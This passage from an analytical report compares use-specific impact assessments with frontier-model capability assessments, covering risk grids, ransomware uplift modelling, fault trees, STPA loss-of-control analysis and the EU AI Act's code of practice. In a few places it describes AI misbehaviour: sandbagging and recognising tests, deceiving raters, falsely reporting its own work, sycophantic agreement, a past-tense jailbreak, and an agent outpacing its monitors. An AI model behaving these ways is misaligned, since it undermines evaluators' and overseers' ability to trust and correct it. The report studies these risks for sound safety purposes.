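| Hazard | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Grid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
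| Fatal accident | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Longer hospital stays | About once a year | 0 | 0 | 4 × 3 = 12 |

The grid ranks the longer hospital stays first. It also gives the pandemic and the accident the same score, although the pandemic's expected toll is a million times higher. Severity is capped at 5, so deaths beyond that level don't raise the score. A hazard with a likelihood of 1 can score at most 5, so even human extinction at that likelihood would rank below a temporary harm scoring 2 × 3 = 6.

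One way to repair the grid is to rate both columns in powers of ten and add the ratings instead of multiplying them. The pandemic has a chance of 10⁻⁴ and would cause 10⁷ deaths, so its score is −4 + 7 = 3, or 1,000 expected deaths. The accident scores −4 + 1 = −3, or 0.001 expected deaths. Each point now means ten times as many expected deaths, and the scale has no upper limit.

The new score is only as accurate as the probability used to calculate it, though, and the probability of a catastrophe is usually a guess. If experts put the chance of the pandemic anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is between 10,000 and 100 deaths a year. The pandemic would rank above a hazard that reliably kills 500 people a year if the first estimate is right, but below it if the second is. An assessor should therefore show the whole range and say which rankings change across it.

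An expected death toll, which is an average, also understates a catastrophe if it omits the later deaths that the first ones cause. A country can treat and mourn an extra 1,000 victims a year without collapsing, but ten million deaths within a few months could overwhelm its hospitals and leave too few people to run the waterworks, which would kill more people.

Another remedy is to send any hazard that could kill very many people to a separate review, whatever its score on the grid. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that developers set limits on the risks they will tolerate. A separate review is easier to carry out than an exact ranking, because reviewers only need to decide whether a risk is acceptable, not how it compares with every other risk. But they need some evidence that the model could contribute to the hazard. Otherwise every capable model would need the review, and the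 reviewers would soon treat it as a formality.

### Harms that a catastrophe unit hides

Counting deaths creates the opposite problem for people whom AI already harms. Suppose that hundreds of employers use one recruitment model and that its bias costs 50,000 qualified applicants an interview each year. Nobody dies, so the expected toll is zero. In a ranking by expected deaths, this harm would come below even the accident with 0.001 expected deaths a year, although it is certain and affects 50,000 people. (For the problem of finding such harms in the first place, see "Assessing effects that build up across many uses".)

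SB 53 would not count it either, because losing an interview is neither an injury nor one of the outcomes on its list. Other laws deal with discrimination, so this omission is not necessarily a fault, but it becomes one if a developer treats its assessment of catastrophic risk as an assessment of everything that matters. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) similarly objects that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models leaves fundamental rights off its list of specified systemic risks. It argues that large-scale discrimination could threaten society to a comparable degree.

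Human rights organisations have made this complaint for some time. In May 2023 more than 350 AI professionals, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amnesty International's *Global companies must act now to ensure responsible artificial intelligence* (2023) replied that the same people and companies had created the technology and had the power to prevent its harms. It added that a method for finding and preventing harm to human rights already existed. The point about responsibility is strong. The point about method is sound for the 50,000 applicants but weaker for catastrophes, given how much trouble the method has with a pandemic.

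The Berkeley profile and the 2022 scale address the problem by listing widespread bias among the factors that can make an impact severe or catastrophic, so developers who follow them cannot ignore discrimination. But neither document explains how to compare bias with a weapon, so developers still have difficulty when they have to choose between hazards.

To compare the two directly, they would have to decide how many lost interviews are as bad as one death. At a rate of 10,000 to one, the 50,000 interviews would equal five deaths a year, and the pandemic, with its 1,000 expected deaths, would be 200 times worse. At 50 to one, the two harms would be equally bad. There is no agreed rate, and many human rights lawyers would refuse to set one, for the same reason they would not let the hospital trade one nurse's rights for faster recruitment.

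It is better to keep two lists and rank hazards only within each. One would name the people affected and the rights at stake, and the other would give the number of possible deaths and a range of probabilities. Somebody then has to decide openly how much money and time to spend on each list, and answer for that decision, instead of leaving it hidden in the scoring. The hospital can draw up the first list for its own uses. It depends on the model's developer for the second, but it can ask to see that list before signing the contract.

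## Finding hazards from what a model can do

The hospital's assessor can add a question about weapons to her form, but only someone who has tested the model can answer it. Developers of frontier models therefore start from what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, or what it tends to do, such as giving false reports of its own work, and work out what harm could follow. They can do this before anyone has decided what to use the model for.

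To find hazards from what a model can do, a developer first chooses the domains to examine and writes risk scenarios for each. The developer then tests whether the model has the abilities the scenarios require, estimates how much the model would add to the harm, and sets a threshold at which action is required, such as restricting access. Testing for abilities is not enough, because a capability is only a source of risk, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts. Whether a capability leads to harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves.

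### Choosing where to look

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, compared how eight AI companies identify risks. It found no published safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The other five had each chosen a few risk domains.

| Company | Main domains in its 2025 framework | How it chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; AI that does AI research by itself; cyber operations (still under evaluation) | Commissioned research, and discussions with experts, forecasters and other companies |
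| OpenAI | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Mostly internal research into what could kill thousands or cost hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine learning research; misalignment (exploratory) | "Early research", with no formal method described |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | Defined catastrophic outcomes, then mapped the paths that could lead to them |
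| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | No formal method described |

A personnel officer filling in a form about recruitment would think of hardly any of these. The companies also disagree about what to include. Google DeepMind included harmful manipulation, while Anthropic left out highly persuasive models because, after consulting experts, it considered the ability "not yet sufficiently understood". An assessment can omit a hazard because people know too little about it, so the omission is not evidence that the hazard is small.

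Other hazards are missing by design. Meta models a risk only if it is plausible, catastrophic, new and irreparable, and a biased ranking of job applicants is neither catastrophic in that sense nor new. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review advised by more than 100 experts, that only a minority of companies' frameworks cover risks such as large-scale discrimination. Researchers have drawn up longer lists. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six risks, including environmental damage, conflict between states and a gradual loss of human control.

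Meta holds workshops with experts to find domains that nobody has listed, and Google DeepMind says it will keep checking for others. The Future of Life Institute found no such measures in Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic does use red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and pays outsiders who report flaws. Choosing domains is thus much like the brainstorming described in "Listing possible harms, and how many of them assessors foresee", though the participants are weapons experts rather than nurses, and it can fail for the same reasons.

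### From scenario to threshold: ransomware

Researchers have developed the method furthest for cyberattacks, where they have more data than for weapons or loss of control. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, ranging from fraudulent e-mails sent by amateurs to espionage by states. Two cover ransomware, an attack in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them. The hospital could suffer such an attack even if it used no AI.

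A scenario specifies the attacker, the target, the steps of the attack and the harm. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what real attackers do. To estimate how well a model can help with those steps, they used its results on Cybench and BountyBench, two collections of security exercises. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a companion paper (2025), calls such a result a key risk indicator, a measurement of a system's behaviour that serves as indirect evidence of risk. The best scores in October 2025 were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, so the study's results for "current" AI describe models that are now a year old.

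The next step is to estimate uplift, the difference the model makes. Murray and colleagues calculate the expected damage per year, with and without AI, by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The figures below are invented.

| | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 |
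| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 6% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $90 million |

No factor grew by more than 25%, but the damage grew by 80% because the factors multiply. A test that measured only the model's effect on the chance of success would have missed most of the increase.

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the criminals complete the first 80% of the time and each later step 50% of the time once they reach it. The attack then succeeds 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5% of the time. If the model raises one of the 50% steps to 60%, the total becomes 6%. Raising the first step from 80% to 90% would increase the total only to about 5.6%. The developer learns from these comparisons which abilities are most worth testing and where a safeguard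 would help most.

Most of these numbers have to come from people's judgement. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized businesses, discussed their answers and then estimated again. One apparently overlooked the figure for attacks without AI and gave an estimate only a third as high. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to answer as five different experts.

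On the one model that both groups assessed, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%, and the experts' figure for the total increase in risk could be more than ten times Claude's. The Cybench score that represented the best current AI was Claude Sonnet 4.5's, so Claude was in effect estimating the danger of its own abilities. Jackson and colleagues warn about this circularity, which could get worse if models become able to detect when they are helping with an assessment.

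In seven of the nine models, current AI increased the expected damage. The largest increase was for fraudulent e-mails, because AI helps amateurs to personalise them. The two decreases, for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, are hard to interpret. Claude often reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but its estimates also had narrower ranges than the figures without AI, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are more useful for showing experts where they disagree. They also measure only economic loss, so the death of a patient whose records the hospital had lost would count only if someone assigned it a monetary value.

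The last step is to set a threshold, which most developers define by what a model can do. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 framework rated a capability "High" if it could amplify existing paths to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. These thresholds are fairly easy to apply once the model's capabilities have been tested. But Murray and colleagues object that a developer who never measures the risk cannot tell whether its safeguards are sufficient. A threshold for expected damage avoids this problem. If the limit were an extra $20 million a year, the model in the table, which adds $40 million, would need safeguards that halved its effect. Somebody would still have to justify that limit, and the damage estimate would have to be much more reliable than those available now.

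### Fault trees and event trees

Murray and colleagues' calculation is a form of probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear power and aerospace. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. An event tree starts from one event, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each point where a safeguard may work or fail. The five steps of the ransomware attack form one path through such a tree.

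A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome and works back to its causes. Suppose the hospital wants to estimate the chance of losing its patient records for a day. This happens if an intruder gets in and the backups fail. The intruder can get in with a stolen password or through a flaw in the software, and each has a 10% chance in a given year. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 0.1 + 0.1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 19%. If the backups fail 10% of the time, the chance of losing the records is 0.19 × 0.1 = 1.9%.

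That result depends on the backups failing independently of the break-in. An intruder who can get into the network may also be able to destroy the backups, and if every successful intruder did so, the chance would be 19%, ten times higher. AI makes this problem worse, because a model that helps with one step of an attack is likely to help with the others. Jackson and colleagues find that most current risk models still treat the steps as independent, although this is rarely justified. Murray and colleagues partly avoid the problem by estimating each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. Modelling every connection would take a lot of work, since ten quantities form 45 pairs.

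Fault trees also require engineers to know in advance how a system can fail. They can list the ways a valve might stick, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a language model might fail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, criticise current methods for testing selectively and not recording their assumptions. As Jackson and colleagues describe this adaptation, assessors work through a fixed classification of what a system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings let it do and which parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from these features and backward from possible harms, and consider what could go wrong through the system's incompetence as well as its capability. This should leave fewer gaps than choosing a handful of well-known scenarios, although assessors can still overlook a hazard within a category.

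Another engineering method, failure mode and effects analysis, examines one component at a time. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of training a model on human ratings. The model learns to deceive (the failure) because raters reward answers that trick them (the cause), and it later takes harmful actions nobody requested (the effect). An assessor could identify this hazard during training, when there is no deployer to ask about uses.

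The results of all these methods are hard to check. Insurers can compare a flood risk model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues add that many estimates are probably lower bounds, because they cover only the scenarios that someone chose to include. Such an estimate can still help a developer compare two safeguards, but it is poor evidence that a model is safe.

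### Hazards in how people control a model

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is intended for accidents in which nothing breaks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets out the steps. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then diagram who controls what and what information comes back to each controller. For each control action, they consider what would happen if the controller failed to take it when it was needed or took it when it wasn't, and they work out how either could happen.

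*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA and two related methods to an imaginary frontier developer whose programmers use an AI coding agent. It bases the company's safeguards on documents that real developers have published, and identifies eight hazards. One is that the safeguards no longer match what the model can do. This could happen if the safety team stops the agent too late. The monitoring software might flag the agent's behaviour and the staff might follow the correct procedure, but the agent may do the damage while the warning waits in a queue for half an hour.

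The two related methods revealed other problems. In the published material, Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For example, it named someone with authority to expand the use of a model but nobody with authority to reduce it. The companies may have such a person without saying so. Carlucci and colleagues also described four ways in which good safeguards could weaken through ordinary work:

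- Managers relax several safeguards over the same months, because all of them slow the work down.
- The company installs a new model but keeps monitoring software designed for the old one.
- The agent writes so much of the code and its tests that its own habits become the standard for judging its work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before they look at the code, and then check whether the code fits the explanation.

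Testing the model in isolation would not reveal any of these, since they arise from how people work with it. A fault tree would also be a poor way to find them, because a gradual loss of control may not start with a single event. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), an earlier study, similarly found that STPA identified causes that a less structured analysis might miss.

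Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of these problems exist at a real company, and they accept that other analysts could have produced a different list. They also declined to rank the hazards without operational data. More importantly for the choice between uses and capabilities, they started from a described use in a particular workplace. The best current method for finding hazards in the control of frontier AI therefore has something in common with the hospital's assessment, although the people filling in the diagram are safety engineers. ("Assessing an AI agent before its tasks are known" deals with agents whose work is harder to describe.)

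### What developers have reported

According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. This is a weaker finding than showing that the models could provide such help, but no assessment of a recruitment tool or an office assistant would have produced it.

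Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, and the policy led to a series of public risk reports. In the first, Anthropic considered its models' capabilities together with the measures it had taken, and focused on a few "particularly salient catastrophic risks". In one section, it examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. A use-specific form does not cover this risk, because it would come from the speed and amount of research across many users and laboratories.

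Anthropic argued that this risk was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined the argument with access to some unpublished material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still be low, but outsiders had less reason to believe so than the report suggested. Nobody in the hospital could have made that judgement from the published text, so an outside review with access to internal evidence is valuable even when it doesn't settle how high the risk is.

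Anthropic's August 2026 report covered autonomous behaviour, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. In his thezvi blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd that the core threat models left out cyberattacks. He understood the argument that a cyberattack might not be catastrophic enough by itself, but thought a developer has to deal with the danger in practice. The omission matters to the hospital, which is much more likely to suffer a ransomware attack than to be near the release of a biological weapon.

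### What tests before release miss

The most obvious gap is outside the chosen domains. If nobody at the developer considers an ability dangerous, nobody writes a scenario or designs a test for it. Even within a domain, testers cannot try every request. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which simply putting a harmful request into the past tense got around a model's safety training. They also caution that a red team finding nothing does not mean the risk is low, because results vary with the team's members, instructions, time and access.

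Other harms depend on how people respond to a model. In one study described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warm models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or agreeing with false beliefs, but they scored similarly to more reliable models on standard tests. If the hospital's assistant had this fault, it might agree with a nurse who suggested the wrong dose. The developer's tests could miss this, and the harm would also depend on whether a colleague checked the dose.

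A model may also behave differently during a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to recognise a test, and that some have performed below their ability in experiments, which researchers call sandbagging. This undermines capability evaluations, because a low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that it did not show it. The hospital's assessment of its ranking software faces no close equivalent, since a program that scores job applications will give the same application the same score whether an inspector or a real applicant sends it.

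Finally, a model's abilities depend on what people connect to it. A model that can only write text might explain how to find a flaw in a computer network but have no way to connect to the network. If the hospital later gives it a browser, a password and permission to run programs, it might be able to search for flaws itself. Jackson and colleagues therefore prefer to assess the whole system, including its tools. That is sensible, but a developer cannot test its model with every tool that customers may add, some of which will not exist until after release. The developer can test it with powerful tools of its own, which shows the model's potential better than testing it with none.

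### Is this an impact assessment with a wider scope?

Someone could argue that all of this is an ordinary impact assessment with more hazards on the list. Bengio and colleagues include impact assessments among the methods for analysing the risks of general-purpose AI, alongside red-teaming and probabilistic risk assessment. The reasoning is also similar. In both cases the assessor traces causal paths from a hazard to a harm, and can examine only the paths that somebody has thought of. In one such path, a mother misses an interview because the software marks down career gaps and the officer reads only thirty applications. In another, a hospital loses its records because a criminal uses a model to get past a weak safeguard.

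The evidence for the two paths comes from different places, though. The hospital can check most of the first path itself by reviewing its own procedures and counting whom the software rejects. The second path includes a claim about what the model can do for a skilled criminal. The hospital would not learn whether that claim is true by adding ransomware to its form, because testing it takes experiments with full access to the model and enough knowledge of real attacks to interpret the results.

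A capability assessment does not find everything a single-use assessment finds, so it is not simply a wider version of one. For example, Anthropic's reports could be correct about every catastrophic risk they cover and still contain nothing about nurses with foreign diplomas.

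## The EU AI Act: assessing models for systemic risk and uses for effects on rights

The EU AI Act requires assessments of both uses and models, but from different organisations. Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs). Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

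Article 55 is short, and a code of practice sets out how to comply with it. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the page that carries the official text, signing is voluntary. Providers that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while others must do so another way. The page lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which deals with systemic risk. Meta is not listed.

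| | Deployer's assessment (Article 27) | Provider's assessment (Article 55 and the code) |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What they assess | One use of a high-risk system | A model, including versions without safeguards |
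| When | Before the first use | Before release, and throughout the model's life |
| Which risks | Harm to the people whom the use is likely to affect | Four specified systemic risks, and any others that the provider identifies |
| How | Written answers on six points | Risk scenarios, tests of the model, risk modelling and estimates |
| Who receives the result | The national market surveillance authority | The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI |

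Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure from the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). A public waterworks can therefore let AI software control its pumps without doing one, even though an error could contaminate a city's water. The software's maker still has to manage the software's risks under other parts of the Act, but Article 27 does not require the waterworks to consider which residents a failure would hurt most.

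### How a provider identifies systemic risks

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divide the safety and security chapter into ten commitments, the second of which covers identification. Its Measure 2.1 requires every signatory with a model of this class to examine four specified risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model makes it easier to cause an attack or accident with such materials, or makes the result worse.
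- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A signatory has to assess each of these risks even if it finds the subject too uncertain. Anthropic left highly persuasive models out of its 2025 framework because of such uncertainty, but as a signatory it now has to assess harmful manipulation.

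The provider must also compile a list of other risks that could stem from the model, starting from five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code gives about a dozen examples, including major accidents, discrimination, damage to public mental health and concentration of power. The provider must also consider incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel. The list should therefore depend less on one team's imagination than a list drawn up in a workshop.

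The provider then compares each risk on the list with the Act's definition of systemic risk. Appendix 1.2 of the code lists three "essential characteristics" based on this definition: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities (those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models), it has a significant impact on the Union market, and this impact can spread along the value chain. The appendix also lists six contributing characteristics, including whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities or reach, takes effect quickly, or is hard to reverse.

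Suppose a provider lists the risk that its new model will put many programmers out of work within a year, because it can write software for days without help. Only the most advanced models can do this, and businesses throughout the Union could adopt it, so the risk probably counts as systemic. Suppose the provider also lists the risk that the model will invent court judgments, which lawyers might then cite. Weaker models invent things too, so the provider could argue that this risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Comparing the model with weaker ones in this way keeps risks that appear as models improve but tends to exclude faults that most models share, even if those faults harm many people.

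To help the provider look for causes of systemic risk, Appendix 1.3 lists 14 capabilities, such as planning far ahead, and 10 propensities, such as discriminatory bias. It also lists 13 other factors, including the number of users, the level of human oversight and the vulnerability of the setting. A deployer usually knows more about oversight and setting than the provider, who has to make assumptions about them. The code requires the provider to explain its assumptions and uncertainties to the AI Office.

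Under Measure 2.2, the provider develops scenarios for each risk it has identified. Its single sentence requires the number and detail of the scenarios to be "appropriate" but sets no minimum. For cyber offence, a provider might describe an intelligence service that needs flaws nobody else has found to break into a power grid, and a teenager who needs step-by-step help with known flaws to break into a school's computers. A provider that wrote only about the intelligence service could fail to test how much its model helps beginners.

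A provider can write a scenario without naming the people harmed, so it avoids the difficulty with point (c) of a FRIA. It can start from the break-in and work out afterwards who would lose electricity.

### How the provider analyses the risks

For each identified risk, Commitment 3 requires information from sources other than the model, tests of the model, risk modelling, an estimate of probability and severity, and monitoring after release. Frontier developers already used most of these methods (see "Finding hazards from what a model can do"). The code makes them a standard procedure and addresses some of their weaknesses.

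One weakness is that developers test mainly for abilities they already suspect. Samwald and colleagues therefore require tests to include open-ended exploration of the model, so that testers might notice unexpected behaviour. But the exploration has to improve understanding of a risk the provider has already identified. A team exploring what its model can do with viruses might discover an unexpected skill in chemistry, but probably not that the model gives worse answers to people who write in dialect.

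The code gives outsiders a larger role than most companies' own policies did. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to a model on the market, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no more dangerous than an accepted earlier one. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The code also mentions surveys and community consultations as ways to learn how models affect people, including vulnerable groups, but lets providers choose their methods.

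The rules on estimates are looser. A provider may express a risk as a probability distribution, a word such as "moderate", or a position on a grid, such as "unlikely" and "high impact". Grids can badly misrank catastrophes, but this matters less because the code requires separate criteria for whether a risk is acceptable.

For the four specified risks, these criteria are tiers that the provider defines mainly by what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one the model has not yet reached. For other identified risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It can release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. Article 27, by contrast, requires a deployer that finds a serious risk to describe it and the planned measures, but does not forbid the deployer to go ahead. However, the provider's release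 decision depends on tiers it sets and its own assessment of its model.

The AI Office can check that judgement. By the time a model goes on the market, a signatory must normally give the office a report explaining how it identified the risks, why it considers them acceptable and what its tests showed. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A city that wants to buy software based on the model has no right under this chapter to see the full report.

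All of this analysis begins after the provider has identified its model's systemic risks. If the provider decides that discrimination is not one of them, Commitment 3 does not require it to test for discrimination, which is why people argued so much about the wording of the risk list.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

The argument began when the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, complained that the first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice focused on theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood and paid too little attention to documented harms to fundamental rights (CDT, 2024). Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that some risks an earlier version had called "additional" became "optional" in the third draft. That draft dates from 11 March 2025, and around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the drafting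 process, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the drafters as explaining that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the Act's rules for AI systems and the GDPR. This explanation assumes that such harms depend largely on how a model is used downstream, which is often true. A biased summary of a benefit claim does little damage if an official reads the whole claim, but a family can lose its home if the official reads only the summary.

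Tech Policy Press reports another motive from a workshop for civil society, where a participant spoke of the need to reduce the requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous, so readers cannot tell how much influence this person had on the text.

CDT's main objection was that the other laws leave gaps. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to a product that contains a model with systemic risk unless the product is itself a high-risk system. Only some deployers must carry out FRIAs. The EU's Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The Digital Markets Act, which applies to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, requires no such assessment. CDT concluded that the draft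 would shift the burden to companies further downstream, which know little about how the provider trained and tested the model.

CDT also disputed the drafters' reading of the law. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, but the definition also mentions reach and negative effects on fundamental rights. On the drafters' reading, a provider could set aside discrimination because weaker models discriminate too. CDT thought that scale should count as well, because a fault can affect far more people when the model is widely used. It also cited research in which larger language models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against people who used it. This suggests that a more capable model can pose a greater risk to rights, which counts against the drafters' reading. But the research covers one dialect and earlier models, so a provider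 would have to test whether its own model has the same fault.

A joint letter from civil-society organisations, published by CDT (2025), added that under the third draft, outside evaluators would assess only the risks the provider had selected. If the provider left out discrimination, the evaluators would not be asked to look for it.

Legislators objected too. Representatives of the institutions that had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, saying that providers must assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and that the negotiators had never meant this to be voluntary. Their account of their intent deserves weight, but they also agreed to the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which their letter could not remove from the law.

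Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models to car engines and argued for setting safety standards for the engine instead of certifying every vehicle that contains it separately. The comparison supports her case for assessing models, but it is less persuasive as an argument against assessing products, because European authorities approve whole types of car as well as their engines.

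Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, objected in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, that the list of mandatory risks would exclude smaller developers and researchers. Testing for weapons or loss-of-control risks takes specialists whom a small laboratory may not have. But the safety chapter's drafters expected its duties to affect only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

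The final text drops the optional list and gives critics part of what they wanted. Fundamental rights are one of the five types of risk, and discrimination and privacy are among the examples that a provider must draw on when compiling its own list of risks. But none of the four specified risks is mainly about discrimination or privacy, and a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities to count as systemic. A provider must therefore consider discrimination but can still decide that it is not a systemic risk of its model.

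How often providers will decide this depends on how the AI Office interprets "specific". If the word means that weaker models do not pose the risk at all, most discrimination falls outside the definition. If it is enough for advanced capabilities to make the risk much worse, some discrimination could fall within it, given the research on dialect. The drafters favoured a narrow interpretation, urging the Commission in a statement accompanying the final text to apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

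The final text has one other safeguard, which requires the provider's report to describe how the provider identified risks of all five types. The AI Office can therefore ask why discrimination is missing, but outsiders who see only a summary may be unable to.

### Biased decisions about benefits

To see how the two assessments deal with discrimination, suppose a city's housing benefit software uses a general-purpose model to read each applicant's letter and recommend whether to grant the benefit. The model tends to recommend refusal when a letter is clumsily worded, so applicants who write in their second language are refused more often.

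Article 27 applies because the city is a public body and decisions about essential benefits are a high-risk use. Once the duty takes effect, the city will have to list the groups likely to be affected. An official who has worked at the counter would probably think of people who struggle with the language. The city could then take 200 old letters, have staff rewrite them fluently without changing the facts, and run both versions through the software. If the software recommended refusing 60 of the originals but only 40 of the rewritten letters, at least 20 recommendations would have depended on the writing. Article 27 does not require this test, so the city could describe the risk without measuring it.

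The model's provider might catch the same fault, because the code lists discriminatory bias as a source of risk and the model may be in use in hundreds of offices. But a provider that adopts the drafters' narrow reading could leave the risk out of its assessment, because weaker models also misjudge clumsily written letters.

Even if the city finds the fault, it cannot retrain the model. The company that sold the software must manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or by providing technical information. CDT argues that this excludes risks from the underlying model. CDT probably overstates the problem, since the company could choose another model or have the software rewrite every letter before judging it. The problem is harder to solve if all the available models have the same fault, because then only their providers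 can remove it.

The city could also avoid the requirement for a FRIA if it described the software differently. The Act exempts some systems from the high-risk class when they only prepare for a decision or do a narrow procedural task. A vendor might claim the exemption for software that only summarises each letter for an official. Systems that profile people can never qualify, so eligibility could depend on whether the summary evaluates the applicant. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, wants authorities to apply the exemption narrowly. That seems sensible here, because a distorted summary can lead to a refusal just as a distorted recommendation can.

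### Help with a weapon

In the second hazard, a person with some laboratory training asks a model how to produce a dangerous virus and what to do when an experiment fails. This is one of the four specified risks, so a signatory must examine it even if it thinks the person is very unlikely to succeed. It would write a scenario, have virologists identify the hard steps, and test how much a version of the model without safeguards helps with each. If the model reached a dangerous tier, the signatory would have to add safeguards or hold back the release.

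The city's FRIA would not cover this, because city officials use the model only to read letters about rent. The Act's division of labour works well here, because the organisation with the necessary access and specialists has the duty to investigate.

It works less well for models at the edges of the class. The law presumes systemic risk based on the computing power used in training, but a smaller model that specialises in biology could be more useful to this person than a large chatbot. Such a model might not count as general-purpose, as the dispute about ESM3 showed. Article 55 would then not apply to its developer, even if the developer knew that the model could design toxins.

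The specified risk also covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, so instructions for an ordinary bomb could enter the provider's list only as a risk to public security. Such instructions are not hard to find without a frontier model, and the provider could reasonably conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider would then depend on ordinary safeguards, such as a filter that blocks the request.

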